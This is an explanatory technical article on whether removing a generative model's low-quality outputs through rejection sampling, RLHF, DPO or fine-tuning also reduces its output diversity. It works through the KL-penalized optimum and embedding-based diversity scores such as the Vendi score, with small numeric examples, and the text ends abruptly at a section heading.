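# Does removing a generative model's low-quality samples reduce its diversity, and how can the trade-off be measured?

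## What is the low-quality tail of a generative model, and what counts as diversity?

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples it learned from. Language models, the kind behind chatbots, write text. Diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture is left. Both kinds can produce different results from the same prompt. Developers have many ways to improve those results, but the improved results also tend to be more alike. Some of this loss of variety is harmless, because a model that no longer produces garbled sentences or six-fingered hands produces fewer kinds of output. It is harder to tell whether good but unusual outputs disappear along with the broken ones.

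A generative model can be pictured as a very long list of everything it could produce, with a probability beside each entry. Running the model draws one entry at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Together these probabilities make up the model's output distribution, either for one prompt or for everything the model produces. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which describes a way of training language models to give more varied answers, uses the example prompt "Name a shade of blue". For this prompt, "navy" might have a high probability, "cerulean" a lower one, and a paragraph about sourdough a very small one. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, stresses that the distribution covers every possible text, including refusals, other personas and gibberish as well as the helpful assistant that users know. People see only samples from the distribution and have to estimate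 the rest from them.

The low-quality tail is the part of a model's output distribution that ranks lowest by quality, such as broken images or wrong answers. Statisticians normally use "tail" for the improbable ends of a distribution, but a low-quality tail can contain most of a model's outputs. For example, a weak model may give wrong answers to a hard mathematics problem most of the time.

### From base model to finished product

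A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. The resulting base model imitates that text imperfectly, including its careless parts, so its output distribution contains much that no user would want.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual next steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on chosen examples of the desired behaviour. Preference tuning then uses comparisons in which people mark the better of two outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a second network that predicts these judgements, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly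 on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Developers have adapted the same methods to image generators. They can also change how they sample from a trained model without changing the model itself.

Pretraining pushes a model to match the full distribution of its training data. Preference tuning, according to *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024), aims for a model that produces only text a reward model judges to be good. A model could meet that aim by giving the same excellent answer every time.

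Researchers mostly use embeddings to tell whether outputs have become more alike. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network computes from an image or a text so that similar items lie close together. Two photographs of terriers should have nearby embeddings even if few of their pixels match.

### Low quality is not low probability

A language model's low-quality outputs can include its most probable ones. A model that has learned from human writing should give high probability to text that people find natural, and over a middle range of probabilities it does. But *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) points out that the single most probable translation under a translation model is often the empty string, and that methods that search for the most probable continuation of a story produce dull, generic prose.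 *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) uses the term "likelihood trap" for this pattern, in which probability is a fair guide to quality up to a point, beyond which the text turns into repetition or nonsense.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence will almost certainly never come up. Each sequence with about 60 heads is less probable, but there are so many of them that together they have nearly all the probability. Meister and colleagues propose that language is similar, in that natural text carries roughly as much surprise as the average text from the distribution. Text with much less surprise is boring, and text with much more is hard to follow.

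The same is true of images. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered diffusion models towards the images with the highest probability density under the models. Depending on the settings, they got blank pictures, cartoon-like drawings or blurry photographs, although the training data contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling almost never produces such images. Filtering by probability has a related fault. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that it favours plain subjects on clean backgrounds.

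Probability and quality are separate scales. Every individual photograph or paragraph has a minute probability, so the useful notion of rarity applies to kinds of output. Rios-Sialer defines a text as rare if the model seldom generates it or anything similar. Under this definition, an output can be common or rare, and of high or low quality, which gives four combinations.

| | Good | Poor |
|---|---|---|
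| **Common** | Image: a sharp photograph of a dog on a lawn, facing the camera. Text: a metaphor comparing time to a river. | Image: a portrait with waxy, over-glossy skin. Text: a popular misconception stated as fact. |
| **Rare** | Image: an equally realistic photograph of the same breed, half buried in snow. Text: a metaphor comparing time to a calligrapher. | Image: a person with impossible body proportions. Text: a string of random words. |

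The metaphors come from *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), who asked fifteen language models to write a metaphor about time. Rivers dominated the answers, though a few used glaciers, calligraphers or other images. The flaws in the two portraits are among those described in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025). How common each flaw is varies by model, so the rows on the right are only illustrative.

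The low-quality tail is the whole right-hand column of the table. A developer would like to empty it without changing the left-hand column, where the rare good outputs at the bottom are most at risk. Using probability as a stand-in for quality can remove them. Many text generators discard the least probable next words at each step, which is reasonable because many of those words are bad. But *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) observes that human writers often choose a word that fits the context precisely but that a model ranks low, and a cut-off excludes some of those words. A method that scores quality directly avoids this mistake, but it can still lose rare good outputs if it keeps shifting probability towards whatever scores highest, or if the judge gives outputs higher scores simply for being familiar.

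People also confuse the two scales because a model has few training examples of unusual things, so it generates them less reliably, and many images in the bottom row of the table are indeed failures. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to generate unusual images. When the researchers steered their model strongly towards rarity alone, it could produce bad images, so they added a second signal to keep the images realistic. With both signals, the model produced images that were unusual and realistic, which is good evidence that the bottom-left cell is not empty.

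Deciding which column a sample belongs in also requires a judge. For a sum or a computer program, a test can decide. For a story, it takes human raters or a model standing in for them, and their standards then determine what counts as an error. Rios-Sialer argues that unless people specify which differences matter to them, a quality filter can discard valuable variation as error.

### Several things called diversity

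"Diversity" covers at least two different properties of a model, which Kirk and colleagues measure separately. Per-prompt diversity is the variety among outputs for a single prompt, and across-prompt diversity is the variety among outputs for different prompts. A model that always names Paris when asked for a holiday destination and always names *Emma* when asked for a novel has no per-prompt diversity on either request, even though the two answers are unrelated. An image generator might have the opposite problem, drawing a different street each time it is asked for one but giving every picture the same golden evening light. The first model frustrates a user who repeats a request, while the second model's sameness is noticeable only across many requests.

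Outputs can also differ in wording without differing much in meaning. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) gives two sets of replies to a person who asks what they missed in the first twenty minutes. One set includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" The other includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". A count of distinct words would show plenty of variety in both sets, but only the first varies in content, since the replies in the second all mean roughly that the person missed little.

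Which differences in content matter depends on the request, so *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into eight types. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, so variety is a defect, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many right answers. A mathematics problem may have a single answer but several routes to it, so the useful variety is in the method. For a riddle it is in the creative elements, and for advice about a Mother's Day present it is in the points of view. A measure that treats all these requests alike will sometimes give a model a higher score for getting facts wrong.

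That problem is general. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that diversity without quality is trivial to achieve, since random tokens are as diverse as text can be but useless. Errors differ from correct answers and usually from each other, so a model that makes many of them can look very diverse.

### Two readings of a fall in diversity

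When a model's outputs become more alike after tuning, the tuning may have removed incorrect outputs (error removal) or reduced the diversity of the correct ones (narrowing). Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) draw this distinction in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

Suppose a developer asks a base model for a metaphor about time and samples twenty answers. Ten are garbled, each in its own way. Eight compare time to a river, one to a glacier and one to a calligrapher. The developer then tunes the model and samples twenty more. If the tuned model gives sixteen rivers, two glaciers and two calligraphers, the garbled answers are gone and the good ones keep their original proportions. The set is more uniform only because the errors were removed. If the tuned model gives twenty rivers, it has also lost the glacier and the calligrapher, and that further loss is narrowing.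 Most diversity scores would fall in both cases, so a researcher could not tell from the fall alone which had happened.

A set of eighteen rivers, one glacier and one calligrapher would be harder to classify. Someone who draws twenty answers gets the glacier as often as before, but its share of the good answers has halved. The good answers have therefore become more alike, which counts as narrowing by the definition above, though it is hard to identify a user who is worse off. Researchers who count good ideas per attempt can therefore disagree with researchers who look only at the good answers, without either being wrong about the model.

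Errors and lost diversity harm different people. A user who wants one good answer benefits when errors are removed and mostly has no reason to mind a narrower range of answers, since one good river metaphor will do. The exceptions are users with unusual tastes and users for whom the favoured answer is wrong, who will get the same answer if they ask again.

Losing diversity can seriously hurt someone who samples many times, such as a writer looking for story premises or a programmer who generates many solutions and runs tests to find one that works. The programmer's tests throw out failures anyway, so removing errors beforehand saves little more than computing time. But twenty near-copies of one solution are only about as useful as a single attempt.

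When many people use one model, or a few similar ones, the group loses diversity in a way that no single user sees. Each person gets a good metaphor, for example, without knowing that everyone else got the same one. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) describes this trade-off in writing, where shared help may make each author easier to read but the group's language less varied. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, worry that the effect reinforces itself as people adopt the models' habits of phrasing and reasoning and pass them on.

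Researchers dispute how far this has gone. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined that evidence and concluded that it does not establish the claim, partly because answers to the same prompt share a topic and so resemble each other somewhat, whoever writes them.

Even removing errors may reduce diversity for a population. If the judge of quality marks down a dialect or a minority point of view, the samples that the developer counts as removed errors are a loss of diversity for the people who speak or think that way.

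## How do quality-focused methods remove poor samples, and what else do they change?

A developer can remove poor outputs by discarding them after generation, by training the model on a small set of good examples, or by training it to score well with a judge. All three methods make poor outputs rarer, but they affect the good ones differently. This is easiest to see in a model with only a few possible outputs.

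Suppose a model can produce only four outputs for some prompt: A, B and D with probability 0.3 each, and C with probability 0.1. A judge gives A and C a reward of 1.0, B a reward of 0.8 and D a reward of 0. So D is the low-quality output, C is good but rare, and B is good but scores slightly below A and C.

Entropy is the average of −log p over a model's outputs, where p is the probability of each output. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of outputs, which is 4 for a model with four equally likely outputs and 1 for a model that always produces the same one. The example model starts at 3.7.

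### Cutting off the tail

In rejection sampling, the developer scores each output, discards any that fall below a threshold and draws again. A threshold of 0.5 removes D and scales up the probabilities of A, B and C proportionally, to 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. The effective number falls from 3.7 to 2.7. This drop comes entirely from removing errors, because the ratios between A, B and C stay the same.

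Rejection sampling leaves the model unchanged, so the model keeps producing samples that must be discarded and replaced. In the example, each accepted output takes about 1.4 draws on average, but a model that is right once in a hundred attempts needs a hundred. Developers can avoid this extra sampling by fine-tuning the model on its own accepted samples, which is a form of SFT.

How much diversity a cut removes depends on its threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, B fails as well, leaving A with 0.75, C with 0.25 and an effective number of 1.8. Some cuts are based on probability instead. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) shows that a training method that ignores the training texts to which the model assigns the lowest probability favours sample quality over coverage of the data. Truncation in image generators is a related cut.

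### Scoring every output and charging for change

Preference tuning by reinforcement learning has no threshold. The developer looks for the output distribution p that maximizes

`average reward − b × KL(p‖p0)`

Here p0 is the model that tuning starts from, which has usually been through SFT already but in the example is the base model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖p0), is the average of log(p(y)/p0(y)) over outputs y drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as p moves away from p0. The number b sets how strongly moving away is penalized.

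The best p has an exact formula, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation. First, write both parts of the objective as one sum over outputs:

`−b × Σ p(y) × ( log( p(y) / p0(y) ) − r(y)/b )`

The part in the outer brackets equals the logarithm of p(y) divided by p0(y) exp(r(y)/b). That divisor is not a probability distribution, because over all outputs it adds up to some number Z instead of 1. Dividing it by Z gives a proper distribution:

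`p*(y) = p0(y) exp( r(y)/b ) / Z`

The objective then becomes b log Z − b × KL(p‖p*). Z does not depend on p, and the KL divergence is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when p equals p*.

This optimum multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales. A cut multiplies each probability by 0 or 1 before rescaling. The results for the four outputs are as follows.

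| | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 3.7 |
| D cut off | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.91 | 2.7 |
| Reward optimum, b = 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 3.6 |
| Reward optimum, b = 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| Reward optimum, b = 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.8 |

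At b = 0.1, the model no longer produces the bad output, D, but it has also nearly stopped producing B, whose reward is only 0.2 below the maximum. The cut accounts for the fall in effective number from 3.7 to 2.7, and the further fall to 2.3 is narrowing. At b = 1, the model keeps producing B but still produces D 15% of the time. At b = 0.25, D falls to 1% and B is at 25%. No value of b removes D and leaves B at the 43% it has after the cut, because the same b applies to both reward gaps.

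The penalty also protects variety less than it may appear to. At b = 0.1, a model that always answered A would score 0.880 on the penalized objective, and the model with D cut off would score 0.879. Total collapse therefore scores very slightly higher than removing only the errors, although the optimum scores 0.918.

The narrowing does increase reward. *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimum is closer to the starting model in KL divergence than any other distribution with at least the same average reward. The cut reaches an average reward of 0.91, and raising it to 0.98 requires taking probability from B. Whether that is worthwhile depends on why B's reward is 0.2 short. If B really is a little worse, the developer gets the intended result. If the judge marked B down for being unfamiliar, the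 model has lost most of a good output without any gain in quality.

The value of b means little by itself because only the ratio of reward to b enters the formula. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calculates the b needed to reach a given accuracy when the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. To be right 90% of the time at the optimum, a model that starts at 10% needs a b of about 0.23, and one that starts at 50% needs about 0.45. Developers often set b far lower. With graded rewards, the pressure that remains after the errors are gone then favors some good outputs over others because of small differences in reward.

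### How DPO aims at the same target

In direct preference optimization, Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = b log(p*(y)/p0(y)) + b log Z. The tuned model p* and the starting model p0 therefore together define a reward.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, connects this reward to people's choices. It sets the probability that a person prefers one output to another at 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference between the two rewards. The term b log Z is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. The developer can then adjust the generative model directly until its log-ratios predict which output people preferred. Each training step makes the preferred output more probable and the rejected one less probable. Pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly get the most weight.

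If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the comparisons are plentiful, and the network is flexible enough, DPO ends at the same p* as reinforcement learning, so it narrows the model's output in the same way. Suppose the rewards in the example came from human comparisons. The gap of 0.2 between A and B would mean that people prefer A about 55% of the time. But at b = 0.1, the tuned model would produce A about seven times as often as B, even though the two were equally likely before tuning.

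### Why rare good outputs stay rare

Because the optimum has a formula, researchers can check whether it is diverse before they train anything. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, do so by comparing two outputs at a time ("mode collapse" means that a model ends up producing only one or a few kinds of output). Z cancels again:

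`log( p*(y1) / p*(y2) ) = log( p0(y1) / p0(y2) ) + ( r(y1) − r(y2) ) / b`

The final odds between two outputs depend only on their starting odds and on their reward gap divided by b. If the starting odds are even, the final odds equal the exponential of the gap divided by b. At b = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a gap of 0.1 then makes the higher-scoring output about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. The exponential also magnifies random error in the judge's scores.

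If the rewards are equal, the last term disappears whatever the value of b, and the odds stay at their starting value. A and C both have a reward of 1.0 in the example, so A remains three times as common as C in every row of the table, even as C becomes more frequent and B and D become rarer. Pass/fail rewards score all correct answers equally, so a correct solution that the starting model rarely finds stays rare relative to the usual one.

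When both the rewards and the starting odds differ, the penalty strength b determines which output is more common after training. B is more common than C in the base model but has a lower reward, and the two become equally common at b = 0.2/log 3, or about 0.18. Below that value, C is more common. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a small simulation with two good regions. By the formula, the switch should occur at b = 0.132, and the trained model switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

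They conclude that collapse usually comes from the objective itself. With a weak penalty, or with equal rewards and very uneven starting odds, the best possible solution has one dominant answer, so more computing power or a better training algorithm would not prevent it.

The argument about unequal rewards is convincing, and the example supports it. The argument about equal rewards depends on the meaning of collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as diverse only if every high-reward output has a high probability. The example's base model already fails that standard, because C has a probability of only 0.1. But if collapse means that good outputs become more alike than they were, pass/fail rewards cause none at the optimum. Dymetman proves that with such a reward, as b approaches zero, the optimum approaches the starting model with its incorrect outputs removed. In theory, then,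 reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward and a KL penalty builds rejection sampling into the model.

Real training reduces diversity more than the optimum does. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both numbers. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured before training. The formula explains the preference for 1, but it predicts that the odds between the numbers should stay the same in every run, so something in the training process must have shifted them further. One likely reason is that luck in the early samples can decide the outcome, because equal rewards favour neither number and a weak penalty does little to restore the original odds.

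### Is reverse KL to blame?

Many papers explain the loss of variety more simply, by saying that reinforcement learning uses the wrong kind of KL divergence. KL divergence is not symmetric. If q is the target and p is the model, the reverse KL, KL(p‖q), averages over the model's outputs, while the forward KL, KL(q‖p), averages over the target. Forward KL becomes infinite if the model never produces something that the target contains, and reverse KL becomes infinite if the model produces something that the target rules out.

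*Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) gives the textbook example of fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimizing forward KL places the curve midway between the peaks and makes it wide enough to span both. Minimizing reverse KL places it on one peak and leaves the other uncovered. This is why researchers call forward KL "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

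Maximizing reward with the usual penalty is the same as minimizing the reverse KL from the model to p*, as shown above, so it seems natural to blame reverse KL for lost diversity. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, name it as a primary cause in language models. *TMPO* (2026) makes a similar case for diffusion models, but overstates it by claiming that the model can collapse onto one mode without penalty. Outputs the model never produces add nothing to the reverse KL, but the probability they lose moves to other outputs, which do add to it. In the four-output example, a model that always answers A has a reverse KL of about 0.38 from the b = 0.1 optimum.

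GX-Chen and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the two-peak picture depends on a model too simple to fit the target. If a model can fit both peaks, either divergence can reach zero, and does so only when the model matches the target. All the narrowing is then already in p* and comes from the rewards, the starting odds and b.

Some researchers propose reversing the penalty so that it measures KL(p0‖p). GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then b p0(y)/(L − r(y)), where L is a constant above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. Equally rewarded outputs again keep their starting odds. If b is adjusted in the four-output example so that the average reward is again 0.98, the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.04, 0.24 and 0.01. B ends up with half the probability it has under the ordinary penalty, because the reversed penalty leaves a little probability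 on D and B's share has to shrink to make up for the lost reward.

Reverse KL can even increase variety. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward that is higher for outputs the starting model produces too rarely. With that reward, the optimum of the ordinary KL-penalized objective is exactly the intended two-peaked distribution.

In theory, removing the KL penalty makes the loss of diversity worse, which suggests that reverse KL is not the only cause. Dymetman notes that without a penalty, a pass/fail objective scores a model that repeats one correct answer the same as one that keeps the full range of correct answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward collapse to maximizing average reward, which a KL penalty counteracts.

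The experiments all show collapse without the penalty, but their results differ on how much the penalty helps. Li and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, on mathematics and database queries. It declined markedly both with a reverse-KL term and with no KL term. On tasks unlike the training data, reverse KL did worse than no KL term.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, found the penalty useful when training a model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks each proof automatically. Without a penalty, training with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, made single attempts more reliable, but the model solved fewer problems in 256 attempts. With a strong penalty (b = 0.1), single attempts still improved, and the model solved nearly as many problems in 256 attempts as the original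 model. The two studies used different tasks and settings, so they do not show exactly when the penalty protects variety.

Even with the penalty, an output can be so unlikely that it almost never appears. At b = 0.01 in the example, B has a probability of about 1.5 in a billion. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that the penalized optimum gives every output a nonzero probability, but that isn't enough to support its conclusion that the model cannot collapse.

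The direction of the divergence matters when a model cannot match its target. Dymetman shows this with three-symbol sequences of 0, 1 and 2, where a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols agree. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the starting model produces a correct one about 35% of the time. In the model to be tuned, the last symbol depends only on the middle one, so the model cannot represent the ideal result, in which all nine correct sequences keep their original proportions.

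As b shrinks, the tuned model concentrates on outputs that are easy for it to produce. At b = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous symbol. At b = 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone. The ideal distribution has an effective number of about 7, while the tuned model's ends close to 1. A model with the same limitation, fitted to the ideal distribution by forward KL, stays much more varied, but only 39% of its outputs are correct, because this mass-covering fit keeps the good outputs mostly by keeping the errors too.

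Kruszewski and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off in Lean. Their target was always the starting model with its incorrect proofs removed, and they varied only the divergence used to approach it. Models trained with divergences near the forward end of the range solved the most problems in 256 attempts, while those near the reverse end were the most reliable on a single attempt. The divergence must therefore have caused the difference, but they leave open whether it did so through the limits of the model or through the course of training.

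So reverse KL contributes to narrowing in models that cannot match their target, but narrowing has other causes. A small reward gap can make even an exact optimum lose B, and a model can collapse without any KL term.

### Narrowing without any reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the clearest counterexample, because it uses no reward and minimizes a mass-covering divergence. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) explains that training a language model to give its examples a high probability is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL from the examples to the model. This strongly penalizes the model for dropping anything the examples contain, but not for dropping things they lack.

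Suppose a developer fine-tunes the four-output model on a hundred curated examples, of which ninety are A and ten are B. A perfect fit gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, with an effective number of 1.4. This removes D, as intended, but it also removes C, which has the highest reward, because none of the examples were C. Real networks generalize and rarely fit their examples this exactly, so C would probably survive at some low level, but training would still push its probability down.

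Small sets also lose rare outputs by chance. If 1% of good answers are of an unusual kind, a random sample of 100 good answers has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

The result therefore depends heavily on where the examples come from. If the developer uses the model's own accepted samples, the target is the starting model with its errors removed, and the good outputs keep their relative proportions, apart from random sampling variation. Often, though, the examples come from another model, called a teacher, which can repeat the same phrasings and methods across millions of answers to different prompts. A student trained with forward KL on the outputs of one or two teachers will, if it learns perfectly, reproduce their restricted mixture of outputs.

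Karouzos and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation in Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers publish the intermediate versions and the training data. The developers trained one branch, Think, with SFT on about 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models. Averaged over fifteen tasks, its answers to the same prompt varied in meaning 62% less than the base model's. Some of the lost variety would have been errors. Variety fell on every task, which suggests that the teachers' uniform style was more responsible than any particular subject matter.

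A second branch, Instruct, started from the narrowed Think model and was trained further on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. After this stage, its variety was 38% below the base model's, so it had regained some of what was lost. This suggests that broader data help, but Instruct also had an extra round of training, and its examples left out the written-out reasoning and included some new tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of broader data.

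The order of the training stages also matters. Preference tuning multiplies the probabilities it starts with, so if SFT has made a good answer very rare, giving it the same reward as the most likely answer will not restore its odds against that answer. After SFT, DPO removed a further 4% of the base model's variety in the Think branch, which had little left, and 23% in the Instruct branch.

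## How is diversity measured from embeddings?

To test whether tuning has made a model's outputs more alike, a researcher can sample a batch of outputs before tuning and another after, and compare their similarity scores. A neural network called an encoder turns each output into an embedding. The researcher computes the similarity between each pair of embeddings in a batch and summarizes these similarities in a single score.

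The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine.

The similarities among n outputs form the n × n similarity matrix K. Suppose a model produces the same picture of a dog twice and the same picture of a cat twice. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the encoder gives the dog and the cat orthogonal embeddings, so their similarity is 0, though a real encoder would give them some similarity.

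| | Dog | Dog | Cat | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Dog** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Cat** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Cat** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### The average distance between pairs

The simplest summary is the mean pairwise distance. Four outputs make six pairs. In the example, the two pairs of identical pictures have a distance of 0 and the four mixed pairs have a distance of 1, so the mean is 4/6, or 0.67. If the model had produced the dog three times and the cat once, three of the six pairs would differ, and the mean would be 0.5.

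The mean distance between pairs of outputs is easy to understand, but it hardly rises once a batch is fairly varied. In a large batch with m equally common and completely dissimilar kinds of output, two outputs picked at random differ with probability 1 − 1/m. The mean distance is therefore about 0.5 for two kinds, 0.75 for four and 0.96 for twenty-five. Going from twenty-five kinds to fifty adds only 0.02.

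Friedman and Dieng (2023) raise this objection in *The Vendi Score* and add that the average ignores whether features vary together. Suppose an encoder represents only shape and colour, so that two pictures have a similarity of 1 if they share both, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. A batch of two red circles and two blue squares has a mean distance (1 minus similarity) of 0.67. A batch of one red circle, one red square, one blue circle and one blue square has the same mean distance, although its four pictures all differ.

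### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng's alternative uses the eigenvalues of K/n, the similarity matrix divided by the number of outputs. With cosine similarity, these have a geometric meaning. First scale every embedding to length 1. Then find the direction along which the embeddings have the largest average squared component, then the direction at right angles to it with the next largest, and so on. The averages are the eigenvalues. They are never negative and they add up to 1, so they can stand in for probabilities in the entropy formula:

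`Vendi score = exp( −Σ λi log λi )`

Here λi is the i-th eigenvalue. The score is an effective number of distinct outputs, like the one for the four-output model in the previous section, but it can be calculated from samples alone, without the model's probabilities. It is n if all n outputs are completely dissimilar and 1 if they are all identical.

With two dogs and two cats, half of the embeddings' squared length lies along the dog direction and half along the cat direction, so the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the Vendi score is 2. With three dogs and one cat, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 1.75. The two batches of coloured shapes have different Vendi scores even though their mean distance is the same.

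| Batch of four | Mean pairwise distance | Eigenvalues above zero | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical pairs | 0.67 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| Every combination of two shapes and two colours | 0.67 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.83 |
| Three identical outputs and one outlier | 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.75 |
| The same batch without the outlier | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows matter most for judging quality-focused tuning. If the outlier disappears, the Vendi score falls from 1.75 to 1 and the mean distance falls from 0.5 to 0. The fall is the same whether the outlier was gibberish or the best of the four, because K contains only similarities. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality. Some later scores weight or filter outputs by quality, and others compare outputs with real data.

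Another property of the Vendi score shows how much errors can inflate it. If a batch consists of two groups that are completely dissimilar from each other, with shares p and 1 − p, then

`score of the batch = exp(H) × (score of group 1)^p × (score of group 2)^(1−p)`

where H is the entropy of the two shares. Take the twenty metaphors about time from the first section: ten garbled answers, eight rivers, one glacier and one calligrapher. Treat every kind as orthogonal to every other. The garbled half scores 10, because each answer is garbled in its own way. The good half scores 1.9, and exp(H) is 2 for an even split. The whole batch therefore scores 2 × √(10 × 1.9), or 8.7. A reader who took this as the number of useful ideas would be badly misled.

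Whether removing errors lowers a diversity score depends on how common the errors are and how much they differ from one another. If the ten bad answers had all been the same refusal, the batch would have scored only 2.8. If that refusal made up 90% of a larger batch and the good answers kept their proportions, the score would be 1.5, and removing the refusals would raise it to 1.9.

### Giving more weight to rare or common outputs

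The Vendi score is one member of a family. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, add a number q, the order, which sets how much rare kinds of output count:

`Vendi score of order q = ( Σ λi^q )^( 1/(1−q) )`

At order q = 0, the score is the number of eigenvalues above zero, so a kind that appears once counts as much as one that appears a thousand times. As q approaches 1, the score approaches the ordinary Vendi score. At infinite order, it is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, so only the most common kind matters. For two equal pairs, the score is 2 at every order, but in an uneven batch it falls as q increases.

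| Order q | Three identical outputs and one outlier | Twenty metaphors, ten of them garbled | Sixteen rivers, two glaciers, two calligraphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 8.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Infinite | 1.33 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Pasarkar and Dieng recommend measuring diversity with an order between 0.1 and 0.5, because the ordinary score can overlook rare kinds. They recommend infinite order for detecting duplicates. They also found that the image generators whose pictures people most often mistook for real ones tended to memorize training images and produce near-copies of them, so high quality can hide a loss of variety.

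Their advice on low orders has a drawback when some outputs are broken, because varied errors are also rare kinds of output and so get extra weight too. The last two columns of the table compare a batch full of errors with one in which good answers, in their original proportions, replace the errors. The score falls by 79% at order 0.5 and by 50% at infinite order, entirely because the errors were removed. High orders are less sensitive to errors because they give rare kinds of output less weight, but this means they can also fail to detect the disappearance of the glacier and the calligrapher.

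The order-2 score, called the Rényi kernel entropy (RKE) score, is easier to compute. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) gives a formula that needs no eigenvalues, which is 1 divided by the average of the squared entries of K. For three dogs and one cat, ten of the sixteen entries are 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 16/10, or 1.6. When outputs are always either identical or orthogonal, RKE ranks batches of equal size in the same order as mean pairwise distance. The two can disagree when outputs are partly similar, as with the coloured shapes, where RKE is 2.67 for the four different pictures and 2 for the two pairs.

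### Larger batches score higher

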